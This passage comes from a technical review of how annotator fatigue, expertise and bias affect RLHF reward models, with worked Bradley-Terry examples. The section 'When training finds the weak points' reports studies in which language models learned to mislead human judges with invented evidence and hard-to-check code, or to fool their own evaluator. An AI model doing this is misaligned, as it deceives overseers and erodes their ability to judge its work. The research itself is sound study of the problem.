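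Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority's verdict on each prompt, with 50 as the cut-off for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of excluding the less consistent annotators.

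Even that figure is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues favoured borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Small changes in who votes can easily flip the verdicts on such prompts. They also don't report results for a random split of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts change by chance.

More importantly, the researchers measured consistency across different prompts, not across repeated answers to the same one. They took how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the variation among random sets of prompts that the same person had scored. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from dangerous ones may therefore count as less consistent than someone who gives every privacy prompt a similar score. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher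 on average, which could reflect a stricter standard as easily as greater care.

### Adding time to the model

One way to include state is to multiply the reliability function by a factor that changes over time:

β_j(x, t) = β_j(x) · exp(s_jt)

Here s_jt is the state of annotator j at time t, and the exponential keeps β above zero. When s_jt is 0, the annotator performs as usual for that subject. When s_jt is −0.69, β is halved. For the lawyer with β = 2 on legal questions, this lowers accuracy from 88% to 73% when the reward gap is 1.

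An annotator makes only one choice at a time, which is too little data to estimate a separate state s for each choice. The model therefore needs an assumption about how s changes. A simple one is that each value of s equals 0.95 times the previous one plus a small random change, so that s drifts slowly and tends to return to zero. Each choice then also helps to estimate s for the choices near it.

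Alternatively, the annotator may switch between an attentive mode, with the usual β, and an inattentive mode of guessing at random. If q is the share of comparisons made in the inattentive mode, the chance of picking the better answer is (1 − q)σ(βΔ) + q/2. With β = 2 and q = 0.39, accuracy is again 73% at a reward gap of 1. But at a gap of 3, it is 80%, compared with 95% for an annotator whose β has halved. Mistakes on very easy comparisons are therefore a sign of lapses rather than gradual tiring. The mistakes should also come in clusters if each lapse lasts for several comparisons.

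These results are derived mathematically, so they do not show how much real annotators tire. Simulations can have the same limitation. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators partly by mood and fatigue, and some of its tests assume that fatigue worsens performance by 2% or 4%.

Each kind of change needs its own records, along with an anonymous number for each annotator:

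| Change | What to record |
|---|---|
| Gradual tiring or growing practice | Time and order of every choice, and any breaks |
| Lapses of attention | Order of choices, with easy gold items throughout the session |
| A change of standard | Repeats far apart in time, gold items, and the date of any new guidelines |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is only enough to find severe problems. With 20 repeats, someone who repeats their original choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from about 60% to 95%.

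*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's mouse movements as they read and compared answers. Such data could help distinguish someone who skipped the end of an answer from someone who read it and missed a mistake there.

### When fatigue looks like ignorance

Suppose an annotator judges 100 general comparisons in the morning and 100 legal ones in the afternoon, all with a reward gap of 1 and known right answers. Accuracy is 88% in the morning and 73% in the afternoon. The annotator may know less about law, with β = 2 on general questions and 1 on legal ones. Or the annotator may know both subjects equally well, with β = 2 on each when rested, and fatigue may halve β in the afternoon. Both explanations predict the same results, so collecting more data on this schedule would not distinguish them.

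Mixing the subjects at random throughout the day separates them:

| Comparisons | If the cause is ignorance of law | If the cause is fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| General, morning | 88% | 88% |
| General, afternoon | 88% | 73% |
| Legal, morning | 73% | 88% |
| Legal, afternoon | 73% | 73% |

If both causes are present, accuracy on legal comparisons in the afternoon falls to 62%. Random order also keeps the pairs with the smallest reward gaps from clustering at the start or end of the day. If constantly switching between subjects tires annotators, half of them can start with law and the other half with general questions.

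A 15-point difference between two sets of 100 comparisons is about 2.7 times its standard error, so a project could often detect it in one person. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly nine times as many gold items. Most projects would instead have to estimate a typical pattern of fatigue across many annotators and assume that people tire in similar ways.

Even when items are randomly ordered, fatigue looks milder than it is if people stop when they get tired, because the late choices then come mostly from those with more stamina. Shuffling the Setswana tweets also would not have separated the effect of tiredness from that of approaching exams.

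### Less care or a different standard

When annotators take less care, β falls, but the better answer still gets more votes in a large enough sample. A change in their standards alters the rewards. For example, if an annotator starts to care more about a friendly tone than about wrong dates, the reward difference Δ between two answers may go from 1 to −1. If the annotator is as careful as before and β stays at 2, they would choose the answer that is worse by the original standard 88% of the time.

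A difference in annotators' standards can look like a drop in quality. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A single annotator whose threshold shifted over several months could produce a similar pattern.

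Two pairs of prompts in PluriHarms show why the direction of change matters. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. In the pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences mostly cancelled out, and the average scores were 48 and 49. In the pair about tampering with a nuclear reactor, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Asking more people would not remove that difference, because the wording moved scores in one direction.

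Having annotators score the same items twice can reveal a change without showing its cause. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones, but the two annotators' new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, far more closely than their old scores had. The annotators may have moved towards a shared standard. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the texts partly by how much people had disagreed at first, and unusually large disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt.

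Examination boards face the same problem when markers gradually become stricter or more lenient. They commonly check for this by slipping scripts with agreed marks into a marker's pile. Gold items could detect similar shifts in preference labels if they test the standard that may be shifting. For example, a question about a legal deadline would not reveal that an annotator had increasingly come to prefer friendly answers.

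Less care can also increase the effect of an existing bias. Suppose an annotator's taste for long answers shifts their log-odds, otherwise βΔ, by 0.8 toward the longer answer. When the shorter answer is better by 1, an annotator with β = 2 still chooses it 77% of the time. If fatigue cuts β to 0.5 and leaves the taste unchanged, they choose it only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### The rater-state audit framework

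*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is mainly about annotators' standards changing under stress. It defines a rater state shift as a systematic and sustained change in an annotator's state, caused partly by working conditions and other pressures. The shift becomes a rater state confound when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the answers. If these confounds are correlated across annotators, for example because the annotators share working conditions, the result is called correlated rater state bias.

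In a model where the reward depends on the annotator's state, a change in state can reverse a preference. If a fraction f of labels comes from people in the changed state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. For example, with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% chance would rise to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift, even if the annotators work independently.

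Correlation between annotators is a separate problem because it reduces the effective sample size. For groups of n people with a correlation of ρ within each group, the sample size is divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

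They hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice. To test this, they propose looking for gradual changes in people's choices, both within sessions and over months, and checking whether the changes follow recent exposure to distressing prompts. Timestamps can show session length and breaks, and annotator IDs can show whether several people changed together. The analysis must also account for changes in topic, guidelines and the language models that wrote the answers. If choices stay stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

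Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested any of this on preference labels. Their evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read violent or abusive material. Their planned pilot would measure comforting language in the output of three versions of one language model, Tülu 3 8B. One of those versions was trained using preference ratings from another language model, GPT-4o. The pilot could show whether the measures work, but not whether annotators' state caused any difference.

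The direct test would measure whether a person's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but it needs individual records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments that compare people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

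## What do unreliable judgements do to a reward model?

An ordinary reward model has no information about who made a choice or how well that person knew the subject, so it fits all the labels as if they came from one annotator with β = 1. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that three well-known RLHF projects assumed a single annotator, although people in those projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. The harm from this assumption depends on the kind of mistake people make, since some mistakes only shrink the scores while others give the worse answer the higher score.

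### Three forms of error

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by Δ. An annotator with β = 1 and no other fault chooses A with probability σ(Δ). Three changes to this formula cover most of the mistakes described so far:

| Form of error | Chance of choosing A | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Extra noise | σ(βΔ) | Little knowledge of the subject |
| Guessing on a share g of items | (1 − g)σ(Δ) + g/2 | Clicking without reading |
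| Systematic error | σ(Δ + b) | A taste for long or confident answers |

The number b is the influence of a cue such as length. It is positive when the cue favours the better answer and negative when the cue favours the worse one.

If annotators choose A with probability P, and the reward model gives A a lead of d, the average penalty per label is −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − P, so the penalty is smallest when σ(d) = P. With unlimited labels, a model flexible enough to fit any probability therefore learns the gap d = log(P / (1 − P)). These are the gaps it learns in a few cases:

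| True gap | Noise, β = 0.4 | Guessing, g = 0.2 | Systematic error, b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 2.18 | 4.50 |

Noise shrinks every gap in reward between responses by the same factor. Guessing shrinks large gaps far more than small ones, and here no gap can exceed 2.20. Systematic error shifts every gap by the same amount, which reverses the order of two responses when the true gap between them is small.

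Guessing distorts a reward model because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. When g is 0.2, about one label in ten is wrong even if the true gap is 6. A reward model that learned the full gap of 6 would incur a penalty of 6.0 for each wrong label. Its average penalty would be 0.61, almost as bad as the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers the same score. Shrinking the gap to 2.18 cuts the average to 0.33, so a little guessing can hide most of the difference between a poor answer and a dangerous one.

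### Noise and the scale of the scores

Suppose β depends on the prompt x but is the same for every pair of answers to it. The learned gap between answers A and B is then β(x)·r(x, A) − β(x)·r(x, B), where r is the true reward, so the scores β(x)·r(x, a) fit all the labels exactly. As long as β(x) is above zero, the answers to each prompt keep their true order, but their scores are closer together where annotators are less reliable.

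If the true gap between two answers is 1 on both a coding question and a legal question, and β is 2 for code and 0.4 for law, the reward model learns a gap of 2.0 for code and 0.4 for law. Developers then usually train the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. With a penalty of strength λ, the best compromise is to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. When λ is 1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the better answer gets a probability of σ(2.0) = 88% on the coding question and σ(0.4) = 60% on the legal one. The true gap would give 73% on both.

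Changing λ doesn't solve this. Lowering it to 0.2 would raise the legal question to 88% but push the coding question above 99.9%.

The shrinkage keeps the language model closer to its starting point where the feedback was poor, but this isn't sensible caution, because it doesn't fade as evidence accumulates. The learned gap for law stays at 0.4 even after a million labels, when there is no doubt left about which answer is better.

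Developers need only the order of the scores if they generate several answers to one prompt and keep the best-scoring one, but they also need the scale if they combine the score with something else, such as a penalty for length. Suppose they subtract 0.5 from the better answer's score because the answer is long. It still leads by 1.5 on the coding question but falls behind by 0.1 on the legal question, where the true gap would have kept it ahead by 0.5.

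A reward model can be relied on to rank answers correctly only if annotators can judge all the answers to a prompt about equally well. Suppose a legal question has three answers, worth 2, 1 and 0. It takes legal knowledge to see that the first is the best, but anyone can see that the third is useless. Annotators' reliability, β, is 0.3 for any pair that includes the first answer and 2 for the other pair. They then choose the better answer 57% of the time between the first and second, 65% between the first and third, and 88% between the second and third. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting scores are 1.11, 1.23 and 0. The second answer gets the highest score, even though the majority chose the better answer in each pair.

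A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues explains the reversal. When people compare random pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. Here the first answer averages 61% and the second 65%. An answer that few annotators can assess gets little credit for beating an obviously bad one.

### Pooling annotators of different skill

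Most projects pool the labels of many annotators. Suppose half the labels come from an annotator with β = 2 and half from someone who guesses. The chance that a pooled label favours the better answer is σ(2Δ)/2 + 1/4, where Δ is the true reward gap. A reward model that fitted each pair separately would learn true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 as about 0.80, 1.05 and 1.09.

These gaps are inconsistent. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0. If A leads B by 0.80 and B leads C by 1.05, then A should lead C by 1.85, but the labels for that pair imply a lead of only 1.09. The reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot match all three gaps. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit is 1.38, 0.80 and 0. The order is right, but B's lead over C is only 1.4 times A's lead over B, when it should be twice as large. The fitted scores also predict that people prefer A to C 80% of the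 time, but they actually do so 75% of the time.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves the general point with a simple test. In a single Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must equal the probability of the reverse cycle. In the example above, the two probabilities are 0.129 and 0.060, so no single Bradley-Terry model can match the pooled labels.

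According to the proposition, some mixtures of Bradley-Terry models can't be represented by a single Bradley-Terry model. Freedman and colleagues cite it as showing that a single model can't represent a mixture, which is a stronger claim. For instance, a project that collects only two answers per prompt has no cycles of comparisons to test, and some difference in reward between the two answers will always match the pooled choices for that pair. The conflict can still arise indirectly, because the reward model has to score similar answers to different prompts similarly.

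Shirali and colleagues also say that averaging is a fair approximation when the average of the annotators' choice probabilities is close to the probability implied by their average reward gap. This holds when the gaps are small or the annotators are alike. In the example, the average β is 1. For a true gap of 0.2, an annotator with β = 1 would choose the better answer 55.0% of the time, and the pool does so 54.9% of the time. For a true gap of 3, the figures are 95% and 75%.

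The groups in their paper want different things, whereas skilled and unskilled annotators may want the same thing. This difference affects how the Borda count orders the answers. If everyone applies the same standard with a β of zero or more, and skill does not depend on the pair, the pool's chance of choosing the better answer rises with the true gap between the two, so the Borda count puts the answers in the right order however skill is spread across the pool.

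When annotators want different things, the level of noise in their judgements can change how a reward model ranks answers, and less noise does not always improve the ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. With β = 1, the pooled scores put the first answer above the second. Halving β for everyone makes the judgements noisier and reverses that order. The noisier judgements produce the better ranking here because the second answer has the higher average value (5 against 4.5).

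Shirali and colleagues used simulated annotators to measure how much ignoring such differences harms a reward model. They relabelled the Anthropic-HH comparisons with three invented types of people, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the average reward of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. Another, trained only on choices that all three types shared, agreed on 93.9%. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by only about four percentage points, even with sharply opposed tastes. The simulation tested differences in taste, and differences in skill could have a different effect.

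### Systematic error

A cue reverses the order of two answers when its pull towards the worse one is greater than the gap between them (b < −Δ). With reliability β included, the chance of choosing the better answer is σ(βΔ + b), so the order reverses when b < −βΔ. Missing knowledge and fatigue both lower β, so a weaker preference for length or confidence is enough to reverse the order.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, for the same reason that collecting more votes doesn't. When the true gap is 1 and b is −1.5, each annotator chooses the better answer 38% of the time, and the learned gap converges to −0.5. More labels only narrow the margin of error around that wrong value.

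Checking how well the reward model fits the labels may not reveal the problem. If the cue is a property of each answer, such as its length, then the pull b is some weight times the difference between the two answers' lengths. Adding its weighted length to each answer's true reward gives scores that fit the labels perfectly, so the cycle test that exposes a mixed pool would not detect the problem.

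Training a language model on the learned scores then carries the error into its answers. Suppose each extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the learned score and nothing to the true quality. A 600-word answer then gains 2.0 over a 200-word answer. If the longer answer's true quality is lower by 1, it still leads by 1.0 in the learned scores, and training with a penalty strength of 1 gives it a probability of 73%. If the language model can write even longer answers, training will favour those too, including ones much longer than any the annotators saw.

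*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, reports that reward models often put more weight on length or agreement with the user and less on factual correctness. It attributes this largely to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and biases. It proposes including annotators' knowledge in the choice model as a remedy.

### When training finds the weak points

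The clearest experiment on this with real people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared how well people could judge a language model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers so they could measure the judges' accuracy and not just their agreement.

In the first task, the language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the language model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

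The training reward did not come from the people with little time. For the passages, one version of the reward model was trained on careful judgements that other people had made without a time limit, and another on public votes from ChatBot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. These tests stood in for human approval because the students also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

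| Training reward | Judges' error rate before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, careful judgements | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, ChatBot Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that people approved a model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The judges had not become less careful with their time, since they still used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs. When the researchers used correctness as the reward instead, the results improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF itself.

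An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is hard to explain by noise or guessing, which can raise the error rate only to 50%. It suggests that the judges made a systematic error, which the language model learned to exploit during training. The judges' explanations for their decisions fit this. After training, the model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a judge wrote.

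In the formula, b depended on which answers the annotators saw, and training moved the language model towards answers with a strong pull. Annotators who were right most of the time on the starting model's answers could therefore be wrong most of the time on the trained model's answers.

The experiment used small language models that are now old, and people judged single answers as right or wrong instead of comparing two. Wen and colleagues did not vary their judges' skill, so the study does not show how much experts would have resisted.

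Later work finds the same pattern in other settings. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem is partly when people give feedback. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the paper reports that training on such predictions teaches the language model to earn approval without being useful. The paper proposes asking for feedback after the outcome is known. In the deposit case, the tenant would rate the letter after the landlord had replied.

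Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on its own judgements of its solutions instead of people's. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that passed its own evaluation. Including the right answers for 1% or 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This is encouraging for projects with only a few gold items, although the experiment involved no human annotators.

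*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the argument to invented references. Annotators can't tell a well-sourced answer from one that only looks well sourced unless they check the sources, a laborious step that preference projects skip. An expert who doesn't look up the references could be fooled as easily as a lay person.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

No model of annotators will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations, where a program infers the reward from how a person performs a task.

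Their first result is discouraging: when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person whose behaviour almost exactly matches the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the actions in the data. In one example, a person with a particular reward becomes a billion times more likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around the single recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and the construction does not apply directly to a choice between two answers.

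Their second result is more hopeful, but it requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that once raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and assumed behaviour. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve.

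This condition holds for a single comparison if the gap lies within a limited range. Suppose the true gap is 1, the annotator has β = 0.4, and the reward model assumes β = 1. The learned gap is then 0.4, an error of 0.6. If gaps can range from −3 to 3, c is about 0.028 and the divergence is 0.041, so the theorem allows an error of up to 1.7. The guarantee holds but is loose, since an error of 1.7 would be enough to reverse the order of the two responses.

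Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations and with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed behaviour came closer to the players' actual behaviour, and there was no sign that a small error caused a sudden failure.

Larger errors can do more harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. A program that treated them all as merely noisy did far worse than one that knew which bias each person had. The two papers are compatible, because a model that is slightly wrong about how noisy people are is much closer to the truth than one that mistakes a consistent bias for noise.

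In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a β in simulated navigation tasks. This is because a high β makes every mistake count as strong evidence. If an annotator chooses an answer that is worse by 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27% when the program assumes β = 1, but only 0.7% when it assumes β = 5. After a single mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is therefore 40 times lower under the higher β. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a low β when the right value is uncertain.

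That advice suits their setting, in which the program chose among 1,000 fixed reward functions after only five pieces of feedback. It is less suitable for a reward model that can rescale its scores and has plenty of labels. Such a model learns a gap of βΔ divided by the assumed β. If the true β is 0.4 and developers assume 0.2, a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the effect of any misleading cue also doubles. This is harmless here if the assumed β is wrong by the same factor in every subject, because only the units of the scores change, but the reward is distorted if the factor differs between subjects.

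Fitting β can also compensate for some systematic errors. In the simulations with demonstrations, it helped when people cared too much about immediate rewards or remembered only the most intense moment, but not when they were too optimistic. In a study with seven real people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons because the participants answered them almost perfectly. Those comparisons were about routes on a small grid, so the result is weak evidence about comparisons of legal or medical advice.

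### When constant reliability is good enough

There are good practical reasons to assume constant reliability. The assumption requires no records of who judged what, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the formula works well because it captures the important fact that people make more mistakes when the answers are close in value. If every error is plain noise, a reward model trained on enough labels ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, even if the annotators' β values are unknown.

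Several conditions have to hold, however. Annotators must broadly agree about what makes an answer good. They must be about equally able to judge all the answers to a given prompt, and no shared cue can influence them more than the true difference in quality does. Subjects in which annotators are less reliable also need enough labels to make up for the noise. Finally, annotators must be about equally reliable across subjects, or developers must use the scores only to rank answers to the same prompt.

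Everyday requests, such as gift ideas, plausibly meet most of these conditions, though not agreement about what is good. The tenant's question about a deposit does not meet them, because lay annotators can judge the letter but not whether the deadline is correct.

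## How can expertise be written as a function of the task?

To give a housing lawyer more weight on the deposit question and a programmer more weight on code, developers need a formula that turns an annotator and a comparison into a value of β. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) compares about 60 methods for questioning error-prone annotators and states the problem in its most general form, where each annotator has a probability distribution over replies that may differ for every question and change over time. Annotators can also reply "I have no idea", which is useful evidence about their expertise.

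Nobody can estimate such a distribution directly, because an annotator usually answers a given question only once. A usable formula has to assume that performance on some questions carries over to others. The formulas differ mainly in which questions they treat as alike.

### One number per annotator and subject

The simplest context-dependent form is a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each subject. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build up to it from the plain Bradley-Terry model (Model I) and a model with one β per annotator (Model II). Their Model III gives annotator j a separate β for each category k of prompt:

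P(A over B) = σ(β_j^(k) · Δ)

With m annotators and g subjects, the table has m × g entries, so 40 annotators and 10 subjects give 400. Model III becomes Model II if every row is constant and Model I if every entry is 1.

The data must record who made each choice and the subject of the prompt. Gold items with a known reward gap make β easy to fit. If the gap is 1 and an annotator is right with probability a, then β = log(a / (1 − a)), so an accuracy of 88% gives a β of about 2. Without gold items, developers can alternate between fitting the reward model and fitting β. They first set every β to 1 and fit the reward model. They then hold its scores fixed, find the β that makes the observed choices most likely for each annotator and subject, refit the reward model with the new values, and repeat. They also need a constraint to fix the scale, since β and the gap only appear multiplied together.

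Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming every β is known. They suggest estimating the values from past preference data, and do so for PRISM, whose labels came from people.

Once β is known, it changes how far each label moves the reward model. The penalty becomes −log σ(βd), where d is the chosen answer's current lead, and its gradient with respect to d has size β(1 − σ(βd)). When the two answers have equal scores, the gradient is 1.0 for a label with β = 2 and 0.15 for one with β = 0.3. When the reward model scores the other answer higher by 1, the gradients are 1.76 and 0.17, so a dissenting lawyer (β = 2) counts about ten times as much as a dissenting layperson (β = 0.3). The right values of β also remove the distortion between subjects, so that a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1 in both law and code.

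The table's weakness is that it estimates each cell separately. If tenancy and employment law are separate columns, a lawyer who has judged 200 tenancy questions but none on employment law has no expertise estimate for employment law. A new subject starts with no estimates for any annotator.

### A bump around a centre of competence

Liu and colleagues write that earlier work on choosing annotators assumed constant rationality across contexts, and they include Daniels-Koch and Freedman in this. That is a mistake, since Daniels-Koch and Freedman's β already varied with the pair being compared. They replaced subject categories with distance. Each annotator has a centre of competence, and reliability falls as a comparison moves away from it. Their printed formula is:

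β(A, B) = a · exp(‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²)

Here g(A) is a short list of measured features of A, and the square brackets join the lists for A and B into one. The centre is c, the numbers in b set how quickly competence falls off in each direction, and a is the overall scale. (A and B were recorded movements of simulated machines, not texts.)

The exponent seems to lack a minus sign. Suppose there is one feature per answer, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and the centre at (2, 2). A pair with both features at 2 gets β = 1 with or without the sign. A pair with both features at 8 is 6 away from the centre on each, which b shrinks to 3, and the squares add up to 18. As printed, β would be e¹⁸, or about 66 million, so the annotator would be practically infallible far outside their own field. With a minus sign, β is about 0.00000002. The paper calls the function a Gaussian kernel, which has a minus sign, and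 describes pairs far from every centre as having low β. The intended formula is therefore almost certainly:

β(A, B) = a · exp(−‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c)‖²)

With d features per answer, each annotator has 2d parameters for the centre, 2d for the widths and one for the scale, so m annotators have m(4d + 1) in total. Fitting them requires the features of both answers and the annotator's identity. Daniels-Koch and Freedman set the scale to 1, spaced the centres evenly, and gave the resulting functions to four simulated annotators, without fitting any parameters. They suggest estimating expertise from data either by looking at how much an annotator's responses vary across similar comparisons or by training a neural network to predict expertise alongside the reward model.

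A bump could be hard to fit to real choices. Far from the centre, β is almost zero, so shifting the centre slightly changes almost nothing there. A search that starts with the centre in the wrong place may get little information about which way to move it.

Because the centre lies in the space of pairs, β is high only when both answers are close to the annotator's field. Suppose a second annotator has a centre at (8, 8). A pair with features 2 and 8 gets β = e⁻⁹, about 0.0001, from both annotators, although each is an expert on one of the two answers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such pairs inter-domain queries. Two answers to one prompt are usually about the same thing, but one answer to the tenant might cite the statute while the other explains how to negotiate.

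A single bump has one peak, so a lawyer who also writes software would need two bumps. A single bump also implies that everyone guesses when far from the centre, but most people can recognise a useless answer in almost any subject. Adding a constant to β would fix that. If the two halves of the centre differ, β also changes when the same two answers swap places, which makes little sense for expertise.

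### A logistic function of the item's features

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, let reliability rise or fall steadily with the features of an item. Their annotators sort single items into two classes, as when doctors read scans, so their labels are not comparisons. Annotator j has an error spread of

η_j(x) = σ(w_j · x + γ_j)

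where x is the list of features, w_j holds one weight per feature, and a larger η means a less reliable annotator. With D features, the model has m(D + 1) numbers for the annotators.

The correct labels are unknown, so Yan and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which starts from a rough guess at every annotator's accuracy and then alternates between estimating the labels and re-estimating the annotators' accuracy. The procedure also works for comparisons if the hidden label is which response is better.

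The E-step works out how likely each answer is to be the better one. Suppose the current accuracy estimates for legal questions are 88% for a lawyer and 57% for each of two lay annotators. The lawyer chooses answer A and both lay annotators choose B. If neither answer is favoured beforehand, the weight for A is 0.88 × 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.163 and the weight for B is 0.12 × 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.039. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives A an 81% chance of being better, despite the two votes against it.

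The M-step treats these chances as fractional right answers. The lawyer gets credit for 0.81 of a correct label on this item, and the lay annotators get 0.19 each. The program then finds the weights w_j that best predict each annotator's credit from the items' features. It also refits the classifier that predicts the right answer from those features. If the lawyer's credit is high on items with legal terms and low on items with code, the lawyer's weight for legal terms will be higher than the one for code. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

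The result depends heavily on the starting accuracies. If all three annotators start at 70%, A's probability on the same item is only 30%, and the M-step lowers the lawyer's estimated accuracy. When lay annotators share a misconception across many legal items, the procedure can converge with the lawyer wrongly rated as the unreliable annotator. Gold items or enough other lawyers would prevent this.

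Yan and colleagues' own formula also has a flaw. They treat a label of 0 or 1 as a draw from a bell curve around the true class, with η as its spread. Since η cannot exceed 1, every label multiplies the odds in favour of its class by at least e^0.5, or 1.65. A random guess would therefore raise a 50% probability to at least 62%, and three random guesses that happened to agree would raise it to at least 82%. They mention a Bernoulli distribution as an alternative. It gives each label a probability directly, so a label from someone with 50% accuracy can leave the odds unchanged.

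Yan and colleagues' main contribution is a way to use items that nobody has labelled. These items have no effect in the basic model, but a later version penalises the classifier for giving different predictions to similar items, labelled or not. They report clear advantages over methods that ignore the unlabelled items and over methods that ignore who labelled what. Preference projects could use this idea, because language models can write unlimited unlabelled pairs.

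A logistic function can represent an annotator who gets worse as questions become more technical, but it needs an extra feature to represent one who is best at medium difficulty. It also needs many weights if the features come from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, gives the size of LLaMA 7B's internal representation of a text as 4,096 numbers. With 40 annotators, that makes 163,880 weights, including an intercept for each annotator.

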